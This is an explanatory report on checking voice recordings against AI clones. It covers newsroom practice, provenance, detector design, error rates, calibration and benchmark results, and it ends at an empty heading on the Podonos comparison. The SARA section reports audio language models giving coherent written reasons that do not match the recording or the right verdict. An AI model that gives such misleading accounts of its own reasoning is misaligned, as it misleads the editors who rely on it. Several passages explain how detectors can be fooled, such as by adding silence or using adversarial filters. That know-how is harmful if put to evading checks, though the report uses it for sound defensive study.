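# Verifying voice recordings against AI fakes: detectors, newsroom checks and provenance

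## What does it take to show that a voice recording is real or fake?

Audio verification means finding out whether a voice recording is what it appears to be. Journalists did this long before artificial intelligence, because the people who give newsrooms tapes of phone calls and closed meetings tend to have a motive, and because a good mimic or a careful splice could always fake one. Synthetic speech, which is speech produced by a computer model, has made the work harder. Synthetic speech that imitates a particular real person is called a voice clone. The system that produces synthetic speech, either from text or by converting another voice, is called a generator. In early 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. A few months earlier, a clip with the apparent voice of a Slovak opposition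 leader had spread just before that country's election.

In a typical case, an anonymous account sends an editor a two-minute clip in which a voice very like a minister's seems to discuss a bribe. The clip is already circulating, and the editor has about an hour to decide whether to publish it. Publishing a fake would defame the minister and might sway votes, but withholding a genuine recording would deny the public a story it ought to hear. The minister's office will probably call the clip a fake in either case.

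### Making a voice clone

A forger needs a sample of the target's voice and a generator. The forger can type a sentence, which the generator speaks in the target's voice. In voice conversion, the forger instead says the sentence aloud, and the generator keeps the words but changes the voice to the target's.

Many of these systems turn the sample into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. A generator then produces new audio to fit both the numbers and the words. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) describes an earlier system, SV2TTS, that took its embeddings from a network built to recognise speakers and could mimic a new voice from a few seconds of audio. Later systems are mostly "zero-shot", which means they can copy a voice from a short sample supplied at the moment of use, without being trained on that voice.

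Adding voice cloning to an existing model now takes little engineering as well. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) starts from a model that makes video with sound from a written description but doesn't let the user choose whose voice speaks. The researchers added one small layer and trained the model for a comparatively short time. They gave it a short reference recording in two forms, as encoded sound placed before the audio to be generated and as a speaker embedding. They compared it with five specialist cloning systems on 674 pairings of a speaker with a text, using 30 speakers, and it scored highest for resemblance to the real voice on three separate speaker-recognition networks. Developers rank generators with the kind of software that a laboratory might use to confirm who is speaking, so a close match between a leaked clip and a minister's known speeches is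 weak evidence that the minister spoke.

Clear figures on the cost of making a fake are a little old. *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a 2024 guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), cites Hany Farid, a media forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, who thought one minute of speech and a US$5-a-month tool were enough to make a convincing fake. The man who made the Biden clone told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost US$1. Those sums now look like an upper bound, since open-source models with state-of-the-art quality run on a user's own computer without a subscription.

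Local models are also harder to control, because nobody can ban a user who has downloaded one. By contrast, the voice company ElevenLabs banned a series of users during India's 2024 election after the Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which runs a tipline with a dozen media partners, reported misuse, according to an article for the World Economic Forum (2024). Developers know their models can be misused. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes a speech model from November, includes a warning that the model's cloning feature may enable impersonation.

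Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist who works on detecting synthetic media, wrote after its rapid improvement in 2025 that ordinary users and some institutions could no longer tell it from authentic recordings. This is an expert's judgement about voices, faces and video together, not a measurement of voices alone.

### How often fact-checkers meet AI fakes

*What's the harm?* (2026), published in October by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), a fuller account of the charity's work, puts the share at 24% of all fact checks published in the study period, including cases where the checkers suspected AI but did not confirm it. Full Fact's *Annual Review 2025* shows that fact checks with suspected AI involvement rose from four in November 2024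 to at least 27 in October 2025.

Fact-checkers elsewhere see something similar. In India, Chowdhury (2026), in *Annual Report 2025*, counted 219 AI-generated items among the 1,067 fact checks that the outlet BOOM published in 2025 (20.5%), up from 8.35% in 2024. The European Digital Media Observatory's monthly report *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) lists 210 among 1,361 fact checks in the EU and Norway in June 2026 (15%). The Brazilian agency Lupa searched a worldwide index of fact checks and found 160 that identified AI fakes in 2023 and 578 in 2025, as reported by Ferreira (2026) in *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*.

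These totals cover all media. A share for audio alone is much harder to find, partly because the usual categories don't separate it out. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* used a language model to sort 3,876 claims from the first five months of 2026 into 22 types, which include AI images, AI video and fake screenshots but not sound. Fake speech also tends to travel inside a video. In June 2026 forgers altered the words of World Cup commentators to insert racist remarks, according to EDMO, and India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit saw more videos with an added synthetic soundtrack than deepfakes in the 2024 election. One figure for audio comes from the human rights organisation WITNESS, which runs a service that analyses suspicious clips for journalists. Of the six high-impact cases it chose to investigate in depth in 2023, four were audio fakes, GIJN reported. Six hand-picked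 cases cannot support a percentage, but they suggest that audio matters more in elections and crises than its place in the statistics implies.

The editor can't take a quarter as the odds that the minister's clip is fake. The editor would need the base rate, the share of fakes among recordings of that kind before anyone runs a test, and fact-checkers don't sample recordings at random. They pick what is spreading and looks doubtful. Much of what they find is also nothing like a leaked call. BOOM classed 78 of its 219 items as "AI slop", mass-produced filler such as pictures of foreign celebrities at a Hindu festival, and EDMO thinks a craze for fake football fan videos probably explains June's four-point rise. In Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, analysts judged that 46 of 112 items, a mixture of video, audio, images and chatbot statements, had real potential to contribute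 to specific harms such as unrest or fraud, and that the other 66 had little or none.

People also wrongly label authentic media as AI-generated, which happened in about a third of the cases WITNESS has analysed. People send WITNESS material that is already in dispute, so that fraction is a poor guide to recordings in general, but it does show that it is unsafe to assume by default that a recording is probably fake. That assumption also makes it easier for people to benefit from dismissing genuine recordings as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

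### Why sound is harder to check than pictures

Fact-checkers can often rebut a faked video by finding the authentic footage the forger used as a template and showing the two side by side. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* reports that they have consistently found audio-only content harder to identify with certainty. This is in good part because a voice generator copies a voice from a sample and produces a new sentence in it, so there may be no original recording to find. The newsroom would then have to prove that the speaker never said the words, which it cannot do.

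Video also gives a checker more to work with. A street sign, a shadow or the weather can show where and when a scene was filmed, and a single frame can go into a reverse image search. A voice on its own has none of these clues. The labelling rules of *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a collection of real and fake media that circulated in 2024, show how much even researchers with no deadline rely on the picture. When the speaker was visible, labellers could check whether the lips matched the sound. To call an audio-only clip fake, they required at least two detection models to put the likelihood of fakery above 80%, plus further grounds. If the speaker was off camera and nobody could locate the original source, they labelled the clip "unknown". Detectors therefore helped produce some of the labels that researchers use to grade detectors, which is a reason for caution about scores on this kind of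 audio.

People expect a leaked call to sound bad, because the phone may have been in a pocket, the line may have been poor, or a messaging app may have compressed the file. Such noise and distortion can mask both the small flaws a generator leaves and the speech habits that a colleague would recognize, and a forger can easily add them. Shirin Anlen, who managed the WITNESS project, told GIJN that background noise, music and people talking over each other all complicate detection, and that analysts often need to know the person and the way they talk. But bad sound doesn't prove that a recording is fake. GIJN warns that a clip with glitches and inconsistencies in the voice could still be real, and that someone reading a script under extreme pressure may sound unnatural.

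### Three questions about one recording

People who ask whether a clip is "real" may be asking whether the file is a genuine recording, whether the speaker is the person named, or whether what it seems to show is true. The answers can differ for the same clip.

If a human mimic impersonates a minister, the file is a genuine recording of a person talking, and software that looks for synthetic speech would be right to pass it, even though the minister never said the words. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, one reason labellers marked a video "unknown" was that the lips were out of step with the sound and they could not tell whether the voice was AI or a human impersonator.

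A recording of real human speech can still be misleading. In October 2023 the Israeli government released audio that it presented as Hamas radio chatter about the explosion at al-Ahli Hospital in Gaza. The British broadcaster Channel 4 News reported that the dialogue was probably fake, stitched together from two separate recordings. If so, both halves could be real human speech even though the conversation never happened. Similarly, a genuine recording of a hostage's statement may not show what the hostage believes.

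A genuine recording can still contain false statements. A minister, for example, may be lying, joking or repeating someone else's claim. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), a paper on fact-checking podcasts and other spoken media, treats the truth of what speakers say as the same problem whether a human or an AI model produced the audio.

*Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a July report from Princeton University, similarly distinguishes authentication, which confirms that an item is real, from verification, which establishes the facts by comparing several sources. It takes its standard for authentication from the US rules of evidence, which require enough evidence to find that the item is what the person offering it claims. Its example is a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. Authenticating the photograph takes a good deal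 of work and still does not establish that the fragment came from an Iranian missile. Reporters at *The New York Times* had to consult weapons experts to establish that.

Authenticating the minister's clip would mean checking both the file and the speaker, since the source is offering it as a recording of the minister. Verification would mean checking whether a bribe changed hands. Newsrooms usually use "verification" more loosely, for every check before publication, including whether the recording is genuine. The narrower meaning is still useful, because an editor who spends the whole hour on the sound file may authenticate the clip without learning whether the story is true.

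Schellmann and colleagues add that newsrooms can also earn trust by showing the audience how they reached their conclusion. They argue that forgers have an economic advantage because fakes are already cheap to make and getting cheaper. Checking is slow and likely to get slower, they say, because the website, document, public record or voice on the phone that a reporter would check against can now be fake too. An editor who rings a supposed witness to the minister's call, for example, is relying on another voice that could be faked. Their argument draws on a one-day workshop of journalists, technologists and researchers in June 2026, so it reflects what practitioners report and does not measure how long checks take.

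### What each defence can answer

Against fakes of this kind newsrooms have provenance schemes, their own checks and detectors.

Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was changed, such as the signed Content Credentials that some cameras and editing programs attach. It can show which device or organisation produced a recording and how someone later edited it, but not whether the speakers were telling the truth. Anonymous clips seldom have such a record, because social media platforms regularly strip this data from the files people post.

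Newsroom checks, such as tracing the source, calling the people involved and comparing the clip with the minister's diary, are the only defence that can help establish all three of whether the file is authentic, who is speaking and whether the story is true. They are the slowest defence, and they depend on people responding.

Detectors are programs that score how likely a recording is to be synthetic. They don't establish who is speaking or whether the story is true. They need only the file, which is often all the editor has.

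## How does a detector decide that a voice is synthetic?

A detector scores a recording and compares the score with a threshold to decide whether the voice is synthetic. Most current research detectors combine a large speech model, pretrained on recordings of real people, with a smaller classifier trained on labelled examples of real and synthetic speech. *RTCFake*, an April 2026 study of fakes in online calls, still used a pairing from 2022, XLS-R with AASIST, as its state-of-the-art detector.

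### From sound file to score

If the editor uploads the minister's clip, the software first resamples it, usually to 16,000 measurements a second, which discards every frequency above 8,000 hertz. It then cuts the sound to a fixed length. Li, Chen and Wei compared eleven detectors in *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) and gave each one about four seconds of sound, or 64,000 measurements, at a time. They took a random four seconds from longer clips and repeated shorter ones to fill the four seconds.

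The minister's two minutes would yield thirty such windows. A tool that scores only one of them could miss a synthetic passage elsewhere, and one that scores all thirty needs a rule for combining the scores. Averaging can hide one short synthetic passage, while taking the highest score makes a false alarm on a genuine recording more likely, because any one of the thirty windows could cause it.

The speech model then turns each window into lists of numbers called feature vectors. Common models are wav2vec 2.0, its multilingual relative XLS-R, and WavLM. Developers train them by self-supervision, in which they hide parts of a recording and adjust the model until it can predict the missing parts. This requires no labels, so developers can use very large amounts of speech. XLS-R was trained on 436,000 hours of real speech in 128 languages, according to *HyperPotter* (2026). The model therefore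 learns detailed statistical patterns of human speech before developers train it on any fakes.

These models produce one vector roughly every 20 milliseconds, or about 200 for a four-second window. *The Codecfake Dataset and Countermeasures for the Universally Detection of Deepfake Audio* (2024) reduces each XLS-R vector from 1,024 numbers to 128 before classification. No single number represents a property as simple as pitch or loudness.

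AASIST, a widely used classifier from 2022, treats stretches of time and bands of frequency as points in a network. Training sets how strongly each point influences the others, so an oddity in one frequency band can count for more when something else is odd at the same moment. The last layers combine the results into one score. AASIST is much smaller than the speech model. *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports about 300,000 adjustable parameters for the original AASIST and about 2 billion for a detector built on a large version of XLS-R. Developers often train the speech model and the classifier together on the labelled clips, so the speech model also adapts to the task.

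Earlier detectors used features that engineers had designed by hand. One was the spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each frequency band holds from moment to moment. Another was a set of coefficients summarising the shape of that chart, with 60 numbers for every 20 milliseconds in the version Li and colleagues tested. A small neural network then classified the recording from these features. An analyst could say what each feature measured, but the network could use only the information the engineers had kept. RawNet2 and the original AASIST worked from the raw waveform instead, but they learned about speech only from the labelled clips.

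### Misses, false alarms and the equal error rate

A detector can make two kinds of error. A miss is a fake that it labels real, and a false alarm is a real recording that it labels fake. Some research papers reverse these terms. In the ASVspoof competitions, described below, a "miss" is a real recording that the detector rejects.

Suppose a newsroom runs a detector on ten recordings it knows to be real and ten it knows to be fake, and gets these invented scores, where a higher score means more likely fake:

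| Clips | Scores |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 |
| Fake | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 |

The errors depend on where the newsroom puts the threshold:

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.72 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.50, both error rates are 20%, which is the detector's equal error rate (EER). A lower EER is better, and guessing gives 50%. A newsroom more worried about suppressing a true story might prefer a threshold of 0.72, and one more worried about publishing a fake, 0.33.

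The other common measure, the AUC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real clip. The ten fakes and ten real clips make 100 pairs, and the fake scores higher in 92 of them, so the AUC is 0.92. A perfect detector would have an AUC of 1, and guessing would give about 0.5.

### The field's shared test

Researchers compare detectors largely on data from ASVspoof, a series of open competitions that grew out of a conference session in 2013. The name combines "automatic speaker verification", which checks a person's identity by voice, with "spoof", an attempt to fool that check. The 2021 competition added a task of detecting fake speech when no identity check is involved, which is closer to what newsrooms do.

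The latest edition, ASVspoof 5, ran in 2024, and *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) describes its data. Earlier editions relied mostly on about 100 people recorded in studio conditions. The new one uses English audiobooks that nearly 2,000 volunteers read aloud at home or in an office, on their own equipment. Specialists in speech synthesis cloned these voices with 32 methods, which the field calls attacks. Some contributors could test their fakes on stand-in detectors and adjust the fakes before submitting them.

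The organisers split the material into a training set, a development set for tuning and an evaluation set for final scoring. The evaluation set has 138,688 real clips and 542,086 fakes. No speaker appears in more than one set, and each set has its own attacks, so a detector cannot do well by memorising voices or generators. However, several evaluation attacks are altered versions of development ones. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks also include a filter designed to fool a detector, a speaker-verification system or both. The organisers compressed some of the evaluation clips, real and fake, using formats such as MP3 or a phone codec.

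Teams could enter under closed rules, which allowed only the data supplied, or open rules, which allowed pre-trained speech models and outside data. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports an EER of 8.61% for the top closed entry and 2.59% for the top open entry. The organisers' AASIST baseline, which had no pre-trained speech model, had an EER of 29.12%. Both top entries combined several detectors, but most of the strong open entries used pre-trained models, which suggests that pre-training accounts for much of the gap between the two.

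Commercial detectors have since reached much lower error rates. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured an EER of 0.14% for their own company's detector and list four rivals at between 0.38% and 0.79%. The test looked hard in 2024 and is now nearly solved, but it covers only people reading books aloud in English and fakes from generators available by 2024. A furtive phone call sounds different. The leading 2024 entries also had much higher error rates on most other collections of fakes.

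### What pushes a score up

Many generators finish with a vocoder, a component that turns an intermediate representation of the sound into a waveform. Others use a neural codec's decoder, a network that rebuilds speech from a compressed code. Either can leave traces, such as missing frequency bands, unusual energy at high frequencies or slightly wrong consonants.

Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, worked out which traces matter to detectors. They trained three detectors on ASVspoof 5, each combining WavLM with a different classifier, and estimated how much each 20-millisecond slice of a clip contributed to the clip's score. Three researchers then spent about 40 person-hours examining the most influential moments in 100 recordings.

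Three detectors, AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS, had similar equal error rates, between 3.98% and 5.26%, but relied on different features of the audio. Unusually clean silence and sudden changes in background noise made AASIST more likely to score a recording as synthetic. CA-MHFA relied on brief speech sounds, especially "s" and similar consonants, and SLS on abrupt word endings and missing or unnatural frequency bands. For one fake, the strongest evidence was an "s" for AASIST, an "e" for CA-MHFA, and the end of a word and the silence after it for SLS. A natural-sounding breath lowered the synthetic score on all three, but some generators can imitate breathing well enough to produce the same effect.

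Traces of a vocoder or codec don't prove that speech is synthetic. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASVspoof 5* that a genuine recording picks up similar traces when someone compresses it with a neural codec, and that software for cleaning up noisy speech might have the same effect. If the minister's office or a helpful source had "enhanced" a real recording, a detector might flag it as synthetic.

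A detector can also learn an accidental pattern in its training data. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) reports one in ASVspoof 2019, then the field's most established dataset. The dataset's real clips tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end than its fakes, because developers usually trim silence from the speech they use to train generators. A very simple network given only the length of each clip's opening silence reached an EER of 15.1%. Trimming the silence from the test clips raised a more capable detector's EER from about 7% to 35%.

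Researchers call this shortcut learning. The detector scores well because the training and test clips were produced in the same way, so the same incidental difference separates real from fake in both. That difference is no longer reliable in clips from other sources. A person who trims a genuine recording before posting it removes the silence that the detector uses as a sign of real speech, and a forger can add a second of silence to a fake. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) had already warned that a model could become a "horse" in this way, a reference to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

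Recording quality can mislead a detector in the same way. Staněk and colleagues found that all three of their detectors gave high fake scores to genuine recordings after heavy compression. The ASVspoof 5 organisers compressed only evaluation clips, so the detectors had little chance to learn from the training data that real speech can sound compressed.

Silence can also be a genuine clue. A real room has faint background noise that generators may reproduce badly, and *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) found that the content of silence helps detectors recognise converted voices. Developers who strip out all silence therefore lose some real evidence. The ASVspoof 5 organisers instead made real and fake clips more alike in peak volume, total length and the length of silence at either end.

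### Why the published error rate may not be the user's

To find an EER, a researcher uses the scores and the correct answers to pick the threshold where the two error rates are equal. An editor doesn't have the correct answers and gets whatever threshold the product comes with. Published accuracy figures can also rely on a threshold picked using the correct answers. Li and colleagues, for example, calculated accuracy at the EER threshold.

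Suppose a poor phone line halves every score in the invented example. The clips keep their order, so the EER is still 20% and the AUC is still 0.92. But the highest fake score is now 0.49, so if the threshold is still 0.50, the detector labels all ten fakes as real.

Something very similar happened when Staněk and colleagues altered the vectors for silent stretches to resemble genuine silence. The EER of the AASIST detector rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%, but at the original threshold it accepted 99.99% of the fakes as genuine. Its scores still separated real clips from fakes almost as well, but nearly all the fakes' scores had moved below the threshold. The CA-MHFA detector, which relied on speech sounds, barely changed and accepted 5.5% of the fakes.

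For ASVspoof 5 the organisers stopped using the EER as their main measure, because a real user must set a threshold in advance and the two errors rarely matter equally. They assumed that 5% of recordings would be fake and that passing a fake would cost ten times as much as rejecting a real clip. In this report's terms, the cost is then

cost = 1.9 × false alarm rate + miss rate

where the 1.9 comes from (1 ÷ 10) × (95 ÷ 5). A detector that passes everything has a cost of exactly 1. The organisers calculated this cost twice, once at the best threshold in hindsight, which decided the ranking, and once at a threshold fixed beforehand.

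The winner under open rules had a detection cost of 0.075 with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, but 1.0 at the fixed threshold. Fourteen of the 34 open entries, including three of the top four, had a detection cost of 1.0 at the fixed threshold. The winner failed there because its scores were on the wrong scale. Higher scores meant that a clip was more likely to be real, and the fixed threshold, about −0.64, assumed a logarithmic scale. The winner's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so it classified every clip, including every fake, as real. The third-placed team had adjusted its scores to the expected scale, and its detection cost rose only from 0.094 with the best threshold to 0.138 with the fixed one.

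This adjustment is called calibration, and it can be easy. Wang and colleagues showed in 2026 that a one-line conversion of the winner's scores removed most of the problem. Keeping a detector calibrated on new recordings is harder. *WeDefense* (2026), which presents a toolkit for building detectors, calibrated a pre-trained detector on the ASVspoof 5 development set. On the evaluation set, the penalty for errors at the fixed threshold fell from 0.417 to 0.224, still well above the 0.047 on the development set. The paper explains that calibration often fails when new recordings differ from the ones used to set it.

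Some vendors now publish the error figures a user needs. Selvarajan and colleagues counted errors from the verdicts their product returned, without choosing a threshold afterwards. The product missed 302 fakes and raised 219 false alarms on the 680,774 evaluation clips of ASVspoof 5. An editor choosing a detector should ask for both error rates at the threshold the product uses, measured on recordings like the ones the newsroom receives. The probability that a flagged clip is actually fake also depends on how common fakes are among the clips being checked.

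### Detectors that explain themselves in writing

A score comes without reasons that an editor could check. Audio language models, which accept sound as well as text and answer in sentences, seem to provide them. Given the minister's clip, such a model might write that the speaker never takes a breath and the background is too clean, and conclude that the recording is fake.

In *SARA*, Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026) tested how far such reasons can be trusted. They trained five open-source models to comment on six attributes before giving a verdict: the melody of the speech, hesitations, speed, speaking style, signs of life such as breathing, and recording quality. On ASVspoof 2019, two of the models were about 99.9% accurate when they answered directly but only about 96% accurate when they wrote reasons first. Much of the loss came from real recordings that they called fake. Another model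 improved from 92% to 97% when it wrote reasons first.

The researchers also asked the models about the same six attributes in recordings that experts had annotated, and the best model answered 49.4% of the questions correctly. A model's remark about missing breaths may therefore have no basis in the recording. The ASVspoof 2019 results should also be read with caution because of the silence problem. A model could reach the right verdict from the length of a pause and then write a plausible paragraph about intonation.

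Nguyen and colleagues then tried to fool the models. When they added noise or changed the speed and pitch, the written reasons supported the verdict less often, by 14 percentage points on average. An analyst could therefore treat a contradiction between the two as a warning sign. Changing the wording of the fake speech was more dangerous. These attacks succeeded 62% of the time, but the reasons supported the verdict only about four points less often, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. In many of these cases the model gave a coherent explanation for the wrong answer.

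The five models were of moderate size and learned to give reasons by training on explanations written by another AI model, so larger models or human-written examples might produce better results. For now, a written reason is most useful when a person can check it. If the reason given is an abrupt cut 40 seconds into the minister's clip, the editor can play that passage. A general remark that the voice sounds "robotic" gives the editor little beyond the score.

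## Do detectors recognise voices from generators they were not trained on?

An editor rarely knows which generator, if any, produced a leaked clip. Developers train a detector on fakes from particular generators, and a forger may use one that came out later. Generalisation is how well a detector works on generators, speakers, languages or recording conditions missing from its training data.

Published results range from error rates below 1% to no better than guessing. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of detector. Academic teams have mostly tested free, downloadable detectors, many of them trained on fakes from 2019, while companies report on products they keep updating.

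### The In-the-Wild result of 2022

In 2022, Nicolas Müller and colleagues presented In-the-Wild, a collection of about 32,000 clips of celebrities, some genuine and some deepfakes already in circulation. Summarising the results in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) report that detectors that were 99% accurate on ASVspoof data had equal error rates above 50% on recordings from elsewhere.

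New generators alone can't explain why detectors did so much worse on In-the-Wild than on ASVspoof, because the ASVspoof organisers test detectors on attacks missing from the training data. The two datasets also differed in their speakers, microphones, editing and websites. Nobody recorded which generators made the In-the-Wild fakes, so the result showed that detectors failed outside the laboratory, but not why.

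### Changing the generator, the speaker and the source

Later teams made their own fakes so they would know exactly what had changed. *XMAD-Bench* (Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues, University of Bucharest, 2025) contains 668.8 hours of speech in seven languages, with half of the clips real and half fake. In each language, the training speech and an easy test come from Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings. A hard test uses real speech from other sources, such as audiobooks for English and European Parliament recordings for Romanian, and fakes made with a different set of methods. No speaker appears in more than one part. The team also trimmed the silence from every clip and matched the lengths of real and fake clips, which removed two of the easiest shortcuts for detectors.

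The six trained networks ranged from image-recognition designs to the large speech models wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. Their accuracy was usually close to 100% on the easy test and sometimes close to chance on the hard one.

The hard test changed the generator, the speakers and the source of the real speech at once, so its results don't show how much each change contributed to the detectors' poor performance. Some of the "new" methods were only partly new. One English training method used a speech model called VITS followed by a voice converter, and one English test method used VITS with a different converter. That overlap should have helped the detectors, which makes their poor results more striking. The hard English test had only three speakers, so its result depends heavily on their voices.

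Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *TwinShift*, tried to separate the effect of a new generator from that of new speakers. They built six small collections, each with its own generator and speakers, then trained each of four detectors, including RawNet2 and AASIST, on one collection and tested it on the other five. All four were nearly perfect on the collection they had learned from and much worse on the others, and changing the generator hurt performance more than changing the speaker.

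In the same study, a detector trained on generator A might recognise fakes from generator B, even when a detector trained on B failed on A. Detectors trained on the most realistic fakes were no more robust. The researchers concluded that the detectors had learned flaws specific to one generator.

The uneven results may partly reflect differences in the amount and variety of training data. *TwinShift* has 77 hours of material for the generator MeloTTS but only five for ElevenLabs, and 365 speakers for F5-TTS but only four for HierSpeech++. None of the four detectors used a large pre-trained speech model, and each trained on fakes from only one generator. Both conditions make it especially hard to recognise fakes from other generators.

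### Codecs, flow matching and the 2025 generators

A single error rate for fakes from several generators can hide a serious weakness. If a test has equal numbers of clips from 17 generators, and a detector catches every fake from 16 of them but none from the last, its miss rate is only 5.9%, even though a forger using the last generator would evade it every time.

In *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025), Mao, Li and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tested eight detectors against 17 voice generators, one pair at a time. They assumed that the forger uses free software and knows nothing about the detector. No detector was reliable against all 17 generators. Two kinds of generator regularly got past the best detectors. In one, a language model predicts codes that a neural codec's decoder turns into sound. The other uses flow matching, in which a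 model learns to turn random noise into speech along a smooth path.

Most of the older training data came from conventional vocoders, which leave different traces from codecs. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment with the Codecfake dataset in which detectors trained on codec-made fakes had an average equal error rate 41.4% lower than detectors trained on vocoder-made fakes. A codec-made fake can therefore be detectable and still get past a detector that was not trained on such fakes.

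*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) is the most direct test of older detectors on newer generators. Sharma and Wang made 4,600 fakes in English and Spanish with ten generators, eight of them from 2025. They then made ten altered copies of each fake, with changes such as compression, noise or a different speed. With 3,028 real clips, the set came to 53,628. They ran eight downloaded detectors on it without retraining them. Five of the eight were trained on ASVspoof collections, whose fakes are all older than the 2025 generators, so most of the generators were new to those five.

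The best result was an EER of 28.98%, from a network that takes spectrograms as input and was trained on ASVspoof 5. Four of the eight detectors had an EER of 47% or more, and the worst had 57.86%. An EER above 50% means the detector tended to rate fake voices as more genuine than real ones. Every detector had an EER of at least 41% on the voice converter Seed-VC. The ECAPA-TDNN network, built to recognise speakers, had an EER of 10.2% on one generator and 62.7% on another. Mao and colleagues found the same kind of unevenness.

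The processing doesn't explain these failures, since the best EER on unaltered fakes was still 26.7%. But it does make the overall averages harder to interpret, because Sharma and Wang altered only the fakes, so a detector could score better just by reacting to added noise. That may be why heavy white noise lowered RawNet2's EER from 51.3% to 27.9%. The results on unaltered clips are fairer, but the study tested no commercial products, only free detectors trained mostly on data from 2024 or earlier.

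### What happens after retraining

In *AUDETER*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne and Singapore Management University tested whether better training data would fix detectors' trouble with unfamiliar generators. They generated about three million fake clips, more than 4,500 hours in total, with 11 text-to-speech models and ten vocoders. The real speech came from four collections with different styles. The text-to-speech models spoke the same words as the real clips, so detectors could not use the wording to spot fakes.

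On this material, existing detectors missed fakes from the newer generators and called many genuine recordings fake when the speech was unlike their training data. After training on AUDETER, the error rate fell by 44.1% to 51.6%. The best detector, which uses the speech model XLS-R, had an EER of 4.17% on In-the-Wild, the collection on which the detectors of 2022 had done badly.

Wang, Huang and colleagues offer an encouraging explanation. A detector can't learn every possible flaw in advance, but generators share many of their flaws, so training on a varied selection of generators covers most of the others. However, AUDETER takes 19,784 clips of its real speech from In-the-Wild, so their 4.17% figure for In-the-Wild measures performance on unfamiliar voices only if they left those clips out of the training data.

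### Tests that the best systems pass

The ASVspoof 5 results offer some evidence that detectors can recognise voices from new generators. The best closed entry's EER of 8.61% is clearer evidence than the best open entry's 2.59%, because the open entry used outside data that might have included speech from generators similar to those in the test.

Researchers now use the leaderboard introduced in *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) to test detectors in a wider range of conditions than ASVspoof 5's audiobook readings. It scores every system on the same 14 public test sets. Academic institutes and the British company Validsoft maintain it, according to *Catching 98.9 Out of 100 Deepfakes* (2026) by the detection company Modulate. In March 2026, Modulate reported an average EER of 1.10% for its own system, and 1.27% on the In-the-Wild test set.

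*Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained only on open data that did slightly better than Modulate's. Its pooled EER, the error rate when all 14 sets are combined and judged with one threshold, was 1.454% in July, compared with 1.586% for Modulate in March. A simple design trained on public data had therefore matched the commercial leaders on this test, which casts doubt on the idea that only companies can build a good detector.

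It is unclear how much of this is generalisation, because ten of the 14 test sets come from collections that are also among the 19 Lin and colleagues list for training, including ASVspoof 5, CodecFake and Fake-or-Real. Collections usually keep their training and test clips apart, and ASVspoof keeps the attacks apart too. But clips from one collection tend to share speakers' recording conditions, file handling and sometimes generators. The other four test sets, including In-the-Wild, come from collections that aren't on the training list.

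Neural Defend ran the broadest recent test of a commercial product on its own detector, ARCAS 290M. Selvarajan and colleagues sent 5.6 million recordings from ten public collections to the live version. On four collections made up of real and wholly synthetic clips, the EER lay between 0.14% and 2.19%. The fakes included clips from generators that had defeated the academic detectors. No detector in *VoxENES 2026* had an EER below 41% on Seed-VC, but ARCAS missed at most ten of the 161,638 Seed-VC clips. It also caught every fake from MaskGCT, one of the codec-based generators in the Vanderbilt study.

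This lopsided comparison probably reflects the training data as much as the detector's design. Selvarajan and colleagues did not tune the system for any particular benchmark, but their description of it doesn't name its training data. Most of the ten collections had been public for about a year and Seed-VC is free software, so the company could have used them in training, but nobody outside it can tell which of these generators the detector was trained on.

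Two of the product's weak spots look like true failures to generalise. It missed a third of the clips that one codec, the 24 kHz version of DAC, had rebuilt from real speech (253 of 755), and about 5% of those from the vocoder BigVGAN. It also did worse on ML-ITW, a collection of clips of 180 public figures from seven social media platforms, where the fakes come from unknown and largely commercial generators. Its EER there was 11.05%, and at its normal threshold it missed 21% of the fakes and raised false alarms on 4% of the real clips. The best published research detector did much worse, with an EER of 27.65%. Of these tests, ML-ITW is the closest to the editor's situation, but background music and the platforms' compression may account for much of the error.

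### The Podonos comparison

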